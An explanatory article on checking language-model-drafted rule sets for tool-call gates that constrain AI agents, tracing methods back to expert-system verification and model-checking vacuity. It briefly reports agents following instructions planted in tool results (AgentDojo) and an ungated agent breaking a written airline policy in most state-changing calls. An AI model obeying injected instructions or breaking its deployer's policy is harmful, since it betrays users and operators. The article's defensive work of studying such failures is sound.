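# Verifying machine-drafted formal specifications before they govern AI agents

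## From a written policy to a rule that an agent obeys

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are functions that look up an order, change a booking or send money. Companies that deploy agents usually already have policies for this work, written in ordinary language for human staff. A language model can now translate such a policy into a formal specification, which states, in a notation that a program can evaluate, what the agent may, must or must not do. A separate program can then enforce the specification. The translation may contain errors, and verifying a machine-drafted specification means finding them before it takes effect. Much of what people know about doing this comes from expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of the 1970s and 1980s. Their builders had to turn specialists' knowledge into rules and then find the mistakes.

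An easier option is to put the policy in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as the prevailing approach but objects that ordinary language is ambiguous, so nobody can check whether the policy is correct or complete independently of how a particular agent interprets it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the approach with a 26-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service under a written company policy. The agent broke the policy in 66.3% of the tool calls that changed something, or 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation. The share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% when a gate in front of the tools enforced rules that a model had drafted from the same policy.

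### Three kinds of formal specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a small example of what a formal statement adds. A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both fit the English request. A specification can rule out the first by requiring that a number appear in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. A program can test any output against that specification without guessing what the user meant, but the specification is wrong if the user wanted the first list.

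For AI agents, specifications come in three main kinds. The most common in what follows is the rule set for a tool-call gate, a program that checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules and allows or blocks it. In NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, a rule has five parts: an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a predicate (a named condition that is true or false given the recorded facts), and the policy sentence behind it. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the predicate holds. A "precondition" rule blocks them until the predicate holds. The gate computes one function:

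CHECK(tool, arguments, facts) → ALLOW or BLOCK(rule)

For instance, the model drafted a forbidden rule from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The rule guards the tool `update_reservation_flights` and uses the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`.

NOMOS rules can only block, so a call that no rule covers goes through. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), denies such a call by default. Each Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid" and then specifies the user, the tool and the conditions to which it applies. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise.

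A logical constraint is a statement that must be true of a situation as a whole, such as "either the cabin is not basic economy, or the flights stay the same", whereas a rule leads from conditions to one conclusion. A program called a solver checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Yu and colleagues cite Winston and others, who translate tool-use policies into constraints with a model's help and run a solver on every tool call. Constraints can also govern what a model tells people. The product described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) compares a model's answers with a policy written in formal logic.

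Finally, a reward function scores what an agent does, and training adjusts the agent to earn a higher score. A designer might give a refund agent one point for each complaint it settles and subtract ten for each refund that breaks the rules. The function doesn't block any actions, so an error in it changes how the agent learns to behave without producing a refused call that someone could notice.

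### From text to draft to enforcement

This kind of drafting is already a commercial product. AWS announced in March 2026 that customers can write policies in natural language and have a service convert them to Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway between the agent and its tools then evaluates each request against the Cedar policy.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the steps most clearly. Dogwood is a policy language whose rules can also refer to what the agent did earlier in the same session. The drafting service takes the policy document and a schema that lists the agent's tools with their arguments and return values. It first splits the document into atomic rules, since one sentence of a policy often contains two obligations. It then sets aside whatever Dogwood cannot express, such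 as an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest, which names no action that a gate could block. A model translates the remaining rules into Dogwood. Finally, a compiler checks that each draft parses and that every name in it exists in the schema. If a draft fails, the compiler sends its error messages back to the model, which gets a limited number of further attempts.

In one of AWS's examples, a bank requires a supervisor to have approved a charge for refund within the last 30 minutes if the refund is more than $500. The draft forbids calling the tool `issue_refund` when the amount exceeds 500, unless a call to `request_approval` for the same charge returned an approval in the past 30 minutes. The condition on the charge number is easy to overlook, but without it, an approval for one charge would allow a refund on another.

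Other systems differ in how much freedom they give the model at the translation step. In NOMOS, the model may only pick conditions from a fixed vocabulary, which a person prepares once for each domain, and attach them to tools. Because the same model can return different rules for the same text, Yu and colleagues run this step five times and keep the candidates that win a majority. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, let the model write Cedar freely and have two critics check the result: a deterministic checker for syntax, schema errors and contradictions, and a second language model that judges whether the rules match the original text. Their test case, an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, shows why people want machine drafts, since an earlier team had coded guards by hand for only 23 of the rules.

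### Why a gate carries out errors as written

A gate stands outside the agent because nobody can fully trust the agent. A language model may misjudge a situation, and an attacker can plant instructions in a document or a tool result that the model then follows. For this reason, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the gate must be deterministic, so that identical requests always get identical decisions. NOMOS goes further and accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this transfer" has no effect on the decision.

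All this makes a gate hard to get past by persuasion, but it also means the gate can't correct a bad rule. A shop assistant who receives a garbled instruction will usually work out what the manager meant, or ask. A gate only compares values and returns a verdict. As Yu and colleagues write, an enforcement layer without judgement "will execute these defects exactly as written".

During development, Yu and colleagues found a drafted rule that reversed a telephone company's policy. The policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues replayed the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. The rule had no errors of form, since the tool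 and the condition it referred to both existed and it ran.

Subtler errors work the same way. Another of the bank's rules in AWS's Dogwood examples blocks a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The policy doesn't specify whether a failed transfer counts. The model wrote a rule that counts every attempt, which AWS defends as the safer reading for a cap. Suppose a customer's transfer of $40,000 fails for a technical reason and the agent tries again. The gate counts both attempts, a total of $80,000, and refuses the second, although no money has moved. If the bank meant completed transfers only, the rule is too strict: it blocks behaviour the author wanted to allow. The customer will complain about the refusal, but a rule that is too loose, and allows what the author wanted to stop, produces no refusal and may go unnoticed for much longer.

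A language model could restore judgement by ruling on every call. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, does this with checklists compiled from the policy. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt it, simulations took 74% longer on average, and each decision on a state-changing call needed a separate model call. The quality of the decisions also depends on the model used. The alternative is to keep the gate mechanical and work on getting the rules right before they take effect.

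### Expert systems and the knowledge engineer

The builders of expert systems faced a similar choice. An expert system answers questions in a narrow field by drawing conclusions from a knowledge base, which is a set of rules and declarations. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, gave advice on infections. One of its rules ran roughly as follows: if a blood culture contains a Gram-negative, anaerobic rod that probably entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale up to 1) that the organism is a bacteroides. ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system, advised physicians whose patients were receiving experimental cancer treatments.

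The specialists rarely wrote such rules alone. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, describes the knowledge engineer, who translated statements from an expert or a textbook into the program's notation. The engineer knew far less medicine than the expert, so the team regarded communication problems as inherent in the process. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe list the ways ONCOCIN's knowledge could go wrong. The expert's knowledge might be incomplete, inconsistent or mistaken, the engineer might misunderstand it, or someone might misspell a term when entering it. They add that the misunderstandings often went unnoticed until the system gave bad advice.

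The list still applies when a policy document replaces the expert and a language model replaces the engineer: the policy may be faulty, the model may misread it, and the draft may refer to things that do not exist. Knowledge engineering was slow and expensive, and according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) this bottleneck limited the whole expert-system programme, partly because experts often could not put what they knew into words. A written policy is at least already in words, and a model can draft rules from it in one session, so the labour shifts from writing rules to checking them.

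Two further differences make checking more important now. The engineer could go back and question the expert, while a drafting model often has only the document. ONCOCIN advised a physician, who could disregard the advice, whereas a tool-call gate enforces its own decisions.

MYCIN also had a safeguard that today's products only partly reproduce. From 1974, a user could type a new rule in near-English. The program translated it into its internal code, translated the code back into English, and asked the user to approve the result. A doctor could therefore check how the program had interpreted the rule without reading any code. AWS returns each Dogwood rule next to the policy sentence it came from, which helps, but the person comparing them has to be able to read Dogwood.

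### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, such as checking a draft against its schema, from validation, such as asking its author for approval. Barry Boehm described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system", a distinction that Preece applies to expert systems in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. Verification checks an artefact against stated requirements or for internal faults, while validation checks it against what its users want. Preece regards verification as essentially objective. Validation remains partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to compare a formal statement with an informal one.

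Verifying ordinary software often means comparing a program with its specification. A drafted policy rule is itself the specification, so there is no higher-level formal document to compare it with. Verification is therefore limited to narrower checks: whether the rule parses, whether its tools exist, whether it conflicts with other rules, and whether it can ever apply. Expert-system researchers called such irregularities anomalies and wrote programs to search for them.

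Validation checks the rule's fidelity, meaning whether it agrees with what the policy's author intended. Lahiri holds that only the user can finally settle this, though tests and other partial measures can help. Mondl and colleagues use a model critic to try to automate some of that work, but the critic supplies a second reading of the text, which may differ from what the author meant. AWS uses "validation" differently, for the compiler's check on syntax and names, which is verification in Boehm's sense. It warns customers that this check does not confirm that a policy matches what its author meant.

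### A refund policy and its draft

A small invented case brings both kinds of question together. A shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Its written policy has five clauses:

- **P1.** Identify the customer before doing anything else.
- **P2.** Refunds up to $200 may be issued if the item was returned.
- **P3.** Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval.
- **P4.** Never refund a final-sale item.
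- **P5.** Damaged items are always refunded.

The agent has four tools. `find_customer` looks up a customer's record, `get_order` retrieves an order, `refund` pays money back, and `escalate` hands the case to a human colleague. A language model reads the policy and the list of tools and returns this draft, set out here in plain words instead of Cedar:

- **R1.** Not identified: forbid every tool.
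- **R2.** Return requested and amount under 200: permit `refund`.
- **R3.** Amount over 200 and manager approved: permit `refund`.
- **R4.** Final sale: forbid `refund`.
- **R5.** Damaged: permit `refund`.
- **R6.** Return requested, damaged and amount under 200: permit `refund`.

The draft contains several errors that are easy to miss on a quick read. Some are within a single rule, and others come from the way the rules work together. Readers can look for them by choosing a customer, an item and an amount, then working out what the gate would do under the six rules.

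## Anomalies as symptoms of error, and the programs that search for them

Rule R6 of the refund draft never changes what the gate does. It permits a refund under $200 for a damaged item that the customer has asked to return, but R2 and R5 each already permit that refund. It is less clear whether R6 is a mistake. The model may only have repeated itself, or it may have left out part of a special condition for damaged goods.

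R6 is an anomaly in the sense expert-system researchers use, because its form suggests an error but does not prove one. A program can find anomalies by reading the rules alone, but deciding whether there is an error, and which one, takes someone who knows what the rules are for. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) point out in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* that a rule may look superfluous because its author left out a condition or got one wrong, so an apparently surplus rule can be a symptom of missing knowledge.

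Some anomalies are stronger evidence of error than others. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the checker that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built for ONCOCIN in 1982. The checker looked for several kinds of inconsistency, but they considered only conflict certain to be a true error. Duplicate rules are harmless in a system that stops at the first rule to succeed, at least until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. In a system that adds up weighted evidence, duplicates cause one piece of evidence to count twice.

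### Five working assumptions

By 1994 the field had enough checkers to compare, and Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, wrote down five assumptions that most of them shared:

1. The definition of an anomaly depends on the rule language. A clash between "permit" and "forbid" means one thing where forbid always wins and another where it doesn't.
2. Anomalies concern what the rules state (their declarative meaning), and not what happens when a program runs them in some order (their procedural meaning).
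3. A checker finds anomalies by comparing symbols. Two identical rules are redundant in meaning, but the program detects only that they are identical in form.
4. The checker examines the knowledge base and takes for granted certain properties of the inference engine, the program that applies the rules. Someone has to verify the engine separately.
5. An anomaly is a symptom of a probable error.

A fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada shows how the assumption about order can produce a false alarm. One of its rules tested four warning lamps and recommended which circuit cards to replace. Another tested only three of those lamps and recommended a slightly different set of cards. If order is ignored, both rules apply whenever all four lamps match. But the engine used the first matching rule in the file, and the designer had put the four-lamp rule first. Preece and Shinghal's own checker, COVER,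 reported an anomaly because the rules didn't mention the order, even though the system was giving the right advice. Preece and Shinghal still thought the report useful, since anyone who later put the three-lamp rule first would have broken the system without changing either rule. They suggested adding the condition "and not the fourth lamp" to the shorter rule, but that would have made the rules more complex, and the system was left unchanged.

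### A knowledge base in symbols

To define anomalies exactly, Preece and Shinghal treat a knowledge base K as a set of rules R together with a set of declarations D:

K = R ∪ D

Each rule has the form p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₘ → q, which reads "if p₁ and p₂ and so on up to pₘ all hold, then q". The p's and q are literals, meaning simple statements such as "the item is damaged" or their negations. The declarations have three parts:

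D = G ∪ L ∪ C

G contains the goal literals, the conclusions that the system may report. L contains the input literals, the facts that it may receive. C contains the semantic constraints, each a set of literals that cannot all be true together. Preece and Shinghal's example is {male(x), pregnant(x)}, which means that nobody can be both.

In the refund draft, the goals are to permit or forbid a tool. The inputs include "return requested", "damaged", "final sale", "manager approved", "amount under 200" and "amount over 200". The last two form a constraint because no amount is both.

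An environment E is a set of inputs that violates no constraint, or in plainer terms, a case that could really come up. {Damaged, amount under 200} is an environment. {Amount under 200, amount over 200} is not. A conclusion H is inferable if it follows from the rules once some environment supplies the inputs:

infer(H, R, E) if and only if R ∪ E ⊢ H

The symbol ⊢ means "allows one to derive". A rule is firable if all its conditions follow from some environment, so a rule that requires an amount both under and over 200 can never fire. The definition assumes that the rules and inputs do not contradict each other outright, since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. One advantage of keeping the constraints in D and out of the rules is that "male" and "pregnant" can both appear as ordinary conclusions, and the checker detects the conflict when it compares them with C.

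With these notions, each of the four classes of anomaly takes a line:

- **Redundancy:** removing a rule changes no conclusion in any environment.
- **Conflict:** in some environment, the rules yield every literal of a constraint. Preece and Shinghal call this ambivalence.
- **Circularity:** a rule that concludes H can fire only if H is supplied as an input, so H depends on itself.
- **Gap:** in some environment, the rules yield no goal at all. Preece and Shinghal call this deficiency.

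These definitions are demanding because the words "any" and "some" make them cover every case that could come up, including those no tester has thought of. A checker has to establish whether a definition applies without going through the cases one by one.

### Three levels of search

How long the search takes depends on how far the checker has to look. The fastest search examines only how the rules connect. The checker builds lookup tables of all inputs, goals and conclusions, then goes through the rules once. Every condition must be either an input or the conclusion of another rule, because otherwise it can never hold. Every conclusion must be either a goal or a condition of another rule, because otherwise nothing uses it. The checker also lists any inputs that no rule mentions. Preece and colleagues give the example of a rule that concludes PROFESOR where the author meant PROFESSOR. No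 other rule uses the misspelt word as a condition and nobody declared it as a goal, so the checker reports it. Doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the time this search takes.

Loops can also be quick to find. Glover and Greenberg (1988), in *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management*, gave a linear-time method for simple implications. The method tries to order the statements so that each comes after those it depends on, which is impossible if they form a loop.

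At the next level, the checker compares every rule with every other. For n rules this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for the six refund rules and 3,828 for the 88-rule medical policy that Mondl and colleagues used. If two rules have the same conclusion and the conditions of one include all the conditions of the other, as with R6 and R2, the longer rule is redundant. If the conclusions are incompatible instead, the rules conflict. In practice the work stays below quadratic, because the checker can skip the conditions of any two rules whose conclusions are unrelated.

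Comparing rules in pairs misses any anomaly that shows up only when three or more rules are considered together. Suppose there are three rules: professors have a PhD, people with a PhD are graduates, and professors are graduates. The third rule is redundant because it follows from the first two, but no two of the rules look suspicious on their own.

To find such cases, the checker has to trace whole chains of inference. It can start from a goal, find the rules that conclude it, then find the rules that conclude each of their conditions, and so on until only inputs are left. Each complete trace gives a set of inputs that leads to the goal. Preece and Shinghal put the number of paths at about b^d, where the breadth b is the average number of conditions in a rule and the depth d is the average number of rules in a chain. With b = 3, a depth of 4 gives 81 paths and a depth of 10 gives 59,049.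 The checker must then compare every pair of input sets. If each path yields one set, that means 3,240 comparisons at depth 4 and about 1.7 billion at depth 10.

When this search finds a conflict, it reports the chains, the environment in which they all fire, and the constraint they violate. The user then has to decide which of these is wrong. The rules may be faulty, the environment may never occur, or the constraint may be mistaken.

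### Why tracing every chain was feasible

The number b^d stays small when chains are short, so the third level can be feasible. COVER completed the full search on all five real systems that Preece and Shinghal gave it, and never came near the theoretical worst case. The number of rules did not predict how long the search took. Preece and Shinghal suspected, from experience and anecdote, that chains are usually short in practice. If so, they said, faster algorithms would help only a small number of systems.

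Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories reached a similar view using a different method. His method can generate up to 3ⁿ environments for n inputs, since each input can be present, negated or left out. For 25 inputs, the maximum is about 847 billion. But the method reaches that maximum only if the rules distinguish between all those combinations, and nobody had ever written a knowledge base large enough to do so. Ginsberg's program generated 35,000 environments and took 10 hours to check 570 rules, which was acceptable for a job that could run overnight.

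At Boeing, *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations* (Williamson and Dahl, 1993) extended Ginsberg's program to rules with arithmetic, with less encouraging results. The program analysed one knowledge base of 123 rules in just over 5 minutes, but another with 156 rules took about 120 hours. On most of the knowledge bases they tried, it bogged down before the search for errors began. Williamson and Dahl blamed the way the rules were interconnected, which a count of rules does not measure. They worked around the problem by interrupting the computation and checking whatever part was ready, which let them analyse about two-thirds of the rules in the knowledge bases that the full method could not handle. Because of the arithmetic, they also had to use quick approximate tests for whether a set of conditions could hold, so the program sometimes reported errors that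 were not there and missed others.

### From the ONCOCIN checker to COVER

The first tools compared pairs of rules, and later ones checked chains of rules. ONCOCIN's checker made a table of all the rules that set the same parameter in the same context. It then looked for rows that repeated or contradicted each other, and for rows that no rule filled. Suwa and colleagues stressed that the checker could run without patient data and before the rest of the system worked. Earlier debugging aids at Stanford had relied on someone noticing bad advice in a test case.

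*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program Lockheed built for its own expert-system software. Unlike earlier programs, CHECK also searched for circular rules, conclusions that nothing uses and conditions that nothing can satisfy. It built three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule. One recorded how the conditions of each pair of rules compared (same, different, subset, superset or conflicting), and another did the same for their conclusions. The third marked where one rule's conclusion was another rule's condition, which was enough to find loops. CHECK therefore recorded the links between rules but never followed them to look for conflicts or redundancy.

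The ONCOCIN method had a practical weakness: the designer had to assign each rule to a context to keep the tables small. ESC, a tool that Cragun and Steudel published in 1987, grouped the rules automatically by the item they set. This helped only where the rules set many different items. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same item, so nearly all the rules would have gone into one table.

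*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) extended the search from pairs of rules to chains of rules. Its program, KB-Reducer, could in principle find every contradiction and redundancy in a variable-free knowledge base. Marie-Christine Rousset's COVADIS, published the same year, took a very similar approach. Both programs replaced each conclusion with the sets of inputs that yield it. Ginsberg called the collection of these sets the conclusion's label and kept each set minimal, so that no input could be removed from it without losing the conclusion.

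Four rules, adapted from an example by Preece and colleagues, show how this works:

1. University member and enrolled → student
2. Student and no bachelor's degree → undergraduate
3. Enrolled and no bachelor's degree → undergraduate
4. University member and teacher → staff

KB-Reducer starts with the rules whose conditions are all inputs. Rule 1 gives "student" the label {member, enrolled}, rule 3 gives "undergraduate" the label {enrolled, no degree}, and rule 4 gives "staff" the label {member, teacher}. It then moves up to rule 2, which depends on "student", and replaces that condition with its label, so rule 2 applies to {member, enrolled, no degree}. If the declarations state that everyone enrolled must be a member, rules 2 and 3 cover exactly the same people, and one of them is redundant.

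To find conflicts, KB-Reducer compares the labels of incompatible conclusions. Suppose the declarations forbid anyone to be both student and staff. Neither {member, enrolled} nor {member, teacher} contains the other, so ONCOCIN's checker would have skipped the pair. KB-Reducer combines them into {member, enrolled, teacher} and finds no constraint that excludes such a person. An enrolled member who teaches is therefore a witness, which is a concrete case in which the rules contradict each other.

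The method needs a lowest level to start from, so a loop in the rules stops it, and KB-Reducer could then report only the loop. Ginsberg's original test for redundancy also gave different results depending on the order in which the program computed the labels, a flaw he later corrected.

EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK, concentrated on what a checker cannot work out from the rules alone. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues gave developers a language for declaring that two terms were incompatible, that they meant the same thing, or that one was a kind of the other. If one rule concludes "submarine" and another concludes "not ship" from the same conditions, a checker cannot detect the contradiction until someone declares that submarines are ships. EVA took each set of incompatible statements and tried to prove all of them together,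 assuming whatever inputs it needed. If it succeeded, those inputs were the witness, an example of a case in which the rules contradict each other.

EVA was also meant to handle witnesses that could never occur. In one example, the rules are that new big things are expensive and that broken big things are not. They conflict only for something new, big and broken. EVA would prompt the developer to say whether such a thing was possible. If it wasn't, EVA would record a new constraint, so constraints would accumulate as the rules were checked.

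COVER, which Preece began in Britain and continued with colleagues at Concordia University in Montréal, combined these methods and added a search for gaps along whole chains. It also let users run the three levels separately, which saves time and avoids repeated reports of the same error. If two rules conflict, every chain that ends in them conflicts too, so one error can appear dozens of times in the third level's results. Running the pair comparison first shows the error once.

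Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* reports that AT&T developed KB-Reducer but never used it operationally, while Boeing applied its own version to seven systems and found a variety of faults. Lockheed had stopped developing EVA by 1994, partly because its Prolog code was hard to move to other machines.

### Whether the checks had a theory

Preece and Shinghal wrote partly in answer to John Rushby of SRI International, who had argued in 1988 that the theoretical foundation of anomaly detection was poorly understood. Early papers used words such as "consistent" without defining them, and the definition from logic textbooks does not work for rules. In logic, a set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together. "If p, then q" and "if p, then not q" are consistent in this sense, because both are true whenever p is false. But as rules, they contradict each other when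 p is true. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) later developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems.

Preece and Shinghal conceded that the early literature was unclear but held that the old checks could easily be restated in exact terms. Their framework handles the example because a conflict requires only that some environment yield incompatible conclusions, so the two rules conflict if p is a possible input.

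It works only for rules that can be read as statements, however, and the rules in many languages of the time could not. Five years later, Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, still counted the lack of an adequate semantics among the field's main gaps. Rules often worked as commands that added facts to a shared memory or deleted them, so reading them as statements gave only an approximation. Zhang and Luqi also showed why checking a rule base against only the facts currently in memory is not enough. In one of their examples, five rules are consistent with facts P and Q, but adding R makes them yield both D and its negation. The checker therefore has to consider all the facts that could legitimately arise, which someone has to specify.

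Rushby also argued that if tools this crude found so many faults, deeper faults probably remained. Preece accepted that a checker can inspect only the rules it is given and has no information about the world they describe. The drafted rule from the telephone company that forbade payment requests exactly when they were due is neither redundant nor circular, and it need not conflict with any other rule, so it could pass all three levels of search.

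### Which assumptions hold for machine drafts

Drafts for tool-call gates suit this framework better than many expert systems did, because their rules are explicit and separate from the engine. The agent's tool schema also supplies much of what knowledge engineers had to declare by hand, since the inputs come from the tools' arguments and return values, and the goals are the possible verdicts. Preece notes that redundancy and inconsistency can occur in any logic-based rule base, so a checker can look for them without a higher-level formal specification.

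Chains are usually short, too. In the refund draft, every rule leads directly from inputs to a verdict, so the depth is 1 and the third level takes little work. Longer chains can still form when one rule needs a fact that only another guarded tool can provide.

The semantic constraints are the part most likely to be missing. A schema may define an order's status as text and its amount as a number, but not specify that a cancelled order can't also have been delivered. Without that constraint, a checker will report conflicts in cases that never arise. A language model could propose constraints, but these would also be drafts. A false constraint is harder to notice than a missing one because it removes real cases from the search, along with any conflicts in them, instead of producing a false alarm that somebody can dismiss.

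Rule order matters less for a Cedar gate than it did at Bell Canada. The gate gives the same verdict whatever order its rules are in, because any matching forbid rule overrides all the permits. But its verdicts violate another assumption behind most of the checkers, that adding facts never cancels a conclusion. For example, a refund that the gate would allow becomes forbidden when the fact that the item was a final sale is added. A checker can avoid this problem by treating "a permit rule matches" and "a forbid rule matches" as separate conclusions and leaving the gate to combine them. This works unless a condition depends on the absence of a fact, as R1's "not identified" does.

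Procedural meaning is a more serious difficulty. P1 requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, and Dogwood rules can refer to earlier calls in the session. A checker can treat "a supervisor approved this charge in the past 30 minutes" as an ordinary input and compare rules on that basis, but it then cannot tell whether any permitted sequence of calls could lead to such an approval. Researchers who tried to verify procedural expert systems directly mostly got no further than toy problems such as noughts and crosses, according to Preece. Their methods also needed formal requirements to verify against, which the declarative checkers did not.

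Preece and Shinghal also excluded rules with numerical measures of certainty. Gate rules formally meet this condition because they are true or false, although a fact such as "the customer has confirmed" may depend on how a person or program interpreted an ambiguous message. Reward functions do not meet it, because they add up weighted scores. A duplicate forbid rule does not change a gate's decisions, but a duplicate penalty in a drafted reward function is subtracted twice from the agent's reward.

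## Redundant rules, rules that never apply and rules that block themselves

The simplest redundancy is a duplicate: two rules with the same conclusion and the same conditions, in whatever order. In a looser case, one rule's conditions include all of another's. Rule A subsumes rule B if they have the same conclusion and

conditions(A) ⊆ conditions(B)

B then adds nothing, because A applies whenever B does. In the refund draft, R2 and R5 each subsume R6, since each requires only some of R6's conditions.

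Subsumption is often deliberate. Preece and colleagues explain that in some expert systems the general rule is a default, which the engine tries only after the specific rule has failed. The two warning-lamp rules at Bell Canada worked this way, so they gave the right advice despite the anomaly. A Cedar gate applies no such order to permits, so anyone who drafts a narrow permit and expects it to take precedence over a broad one has made a mistake, which can be detected by looking for subsumption.

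Redundancy does more harm in systems that add up evidence. EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN, combined two supporting pieces of evidence of strengths x and y into x + y(1 − x). Accidentally duplicating a rule of strength 0.6 therefore raises the result from 0.6 to 0.84 without any new evidence. A subsumed rule has a similar effect, but Suwa and colleagues add that an expert may intend this and write the more specific rule to add a little weight to the general one. A checker can't tell whether the overlap is deliberate, so they wanted it to show the rules to the expert and record the answer.

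### What R6 might have meant

R6 may be more than repetition. It mentions damage and a $200 limit together, so the limit may have been meant for damaged goods too. If so, the mistake is in R5, which permits a refund of any size for a damaged item, and deleting R6 would remove the only evidence of that mistake. Only the shop can say whether it wanted that limit.

Leaving R6 in place is also risky. It has no effect while R2 and R5 are broad, but it becomes a loophole once somebody narrows them. Suppose the shop later changes R2 to require a receipt and R5 to require a photograph of the damage. R6 requires neither, so it would still permit the refund for a customer without a receipt or photograph.

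### Redundancy across several rules

A rule can be redundant even if no single rule subsumes it. Preece and Shinghal found an example in DISPLAN, a program for planning patients' care that the British health service used. In plain words, three of its rules were:

1. If the patient is lucid, there is no problem with mental state.
2. If the patient is lucid, the assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
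3. If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, there is no problem in that category.

Rule 1 follows from the other two. The developers had introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment without fully updating the knowledge base to use it, and rule 1 was left over. Test cases could not have exposed it, because removing a redundant rule changes no answer. A machine-drafted rule set could end up with redundant rules in the same way if someone redrafts only the policy clauses that have changed.

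Developers sometimes add a redundant rule on purpose, as a shortcut that saves the engine a few steps. Preece and colleagues accept this but want the designer to know about it, because a change to the longer chain of rules may require a change to the shortcut.

When two rules are duplicates, a redundancy check lists both, because each is redundant as long as the other remains. Deleting both removes the permission they grant, so it's safer to delete one rule and run the check again.

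### Rules that can never apply

Preece and Shinghal count a rule that never applies as redundant, because removing it changes no conclusion. A single unsatisfiable condition can stop a rule from ever applying. For example, a rule might depend on a customer's loyalty level when no tool returns it. The cause is usually a misspelt name or a source of information that somebody forgot to connect.

An unusable conclusion is the reverse problem, where the rule may fire but nothing uses its conclusion. The cause may be a misspelling, as with PROFESOR, or a missing rule that should have used the conclusion. The anomaly is harmless if the developers are about to write the missing rule. Cedar rules can only permit or forbid, so this anomaly matters more in languages such as Datalog, whose rules can build on each other's conclusions.

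In other rules, each condition can hold by itself but they can't all hold together. Preece and Shinghal's example comes from a NASA system that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack that let astronauts fly outside the space shuttle. The unit had an automatic attitude hold, or "aah", which stopped unwanted rotation. One rule began with the conditions "aah off" and "gyro on", and its message was that the hold had failed to correct a roll. COVER had been given a declaration that the hold could not be off while the gyro was on, so the rule could never fire. The first condition should have been "aah on", which also fits the message, because the hold must be on to correct a roll. Without the declaration, COVER would have had no basis for reporting the rule.

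A permit that can never apply makes the draft too strict. So does a NOMOS precondition whose predicate can never hold, because its tools stay blocked. A forbidden rule that can never apply makes the draft too loose, and the calls it should have stopped go through unnoticed.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of a rule that never applies. They used the workplace-messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads. One drafted rule was supposed to stop the agent from sending things to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called `recipient`, which the guarded tool did not have, so its condition was always false. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. Yu and colleagues then substituted a broader condition that checks whichever argument names the target, and no attacks succeeded. But the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, with no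 attack present, fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the broader condition blocks any target that the user did not name, including those that the agent legitimately finds by reading.

### Vacuity

Hardware engineers call this problem vacuity. They use model checkers, programs that check whether every possible behaviour of a design meets a requirement. For example, a requirement might be that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A design in which no request can ever occur meets this requirement vacuously, meaning only because the requirement's condition never arises.

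A vacuous pass is easy to miss because most model checkers give an example only when a requirement is violated, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) quotes IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. The researchers said these passes always pointed to a real problem. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and warns that under some definitions of vacuity a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

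A rule that can never fire is the expert-system version of a vacuous requirement, because "if p, then q" is always true when p can never hold. Model checking tests for vacuity in a particular design, but someone checking a drafted policy may have only the policy. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it is unclear how to define vacuity without a system to check against.

Post and colleagues solve this by testing each requirement against the others. In their definition, a requirement φ is vacuous in a set Φ if there is a simpler requirement φ′ such that

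Φ ⇒ (φ ⇔ φ′)

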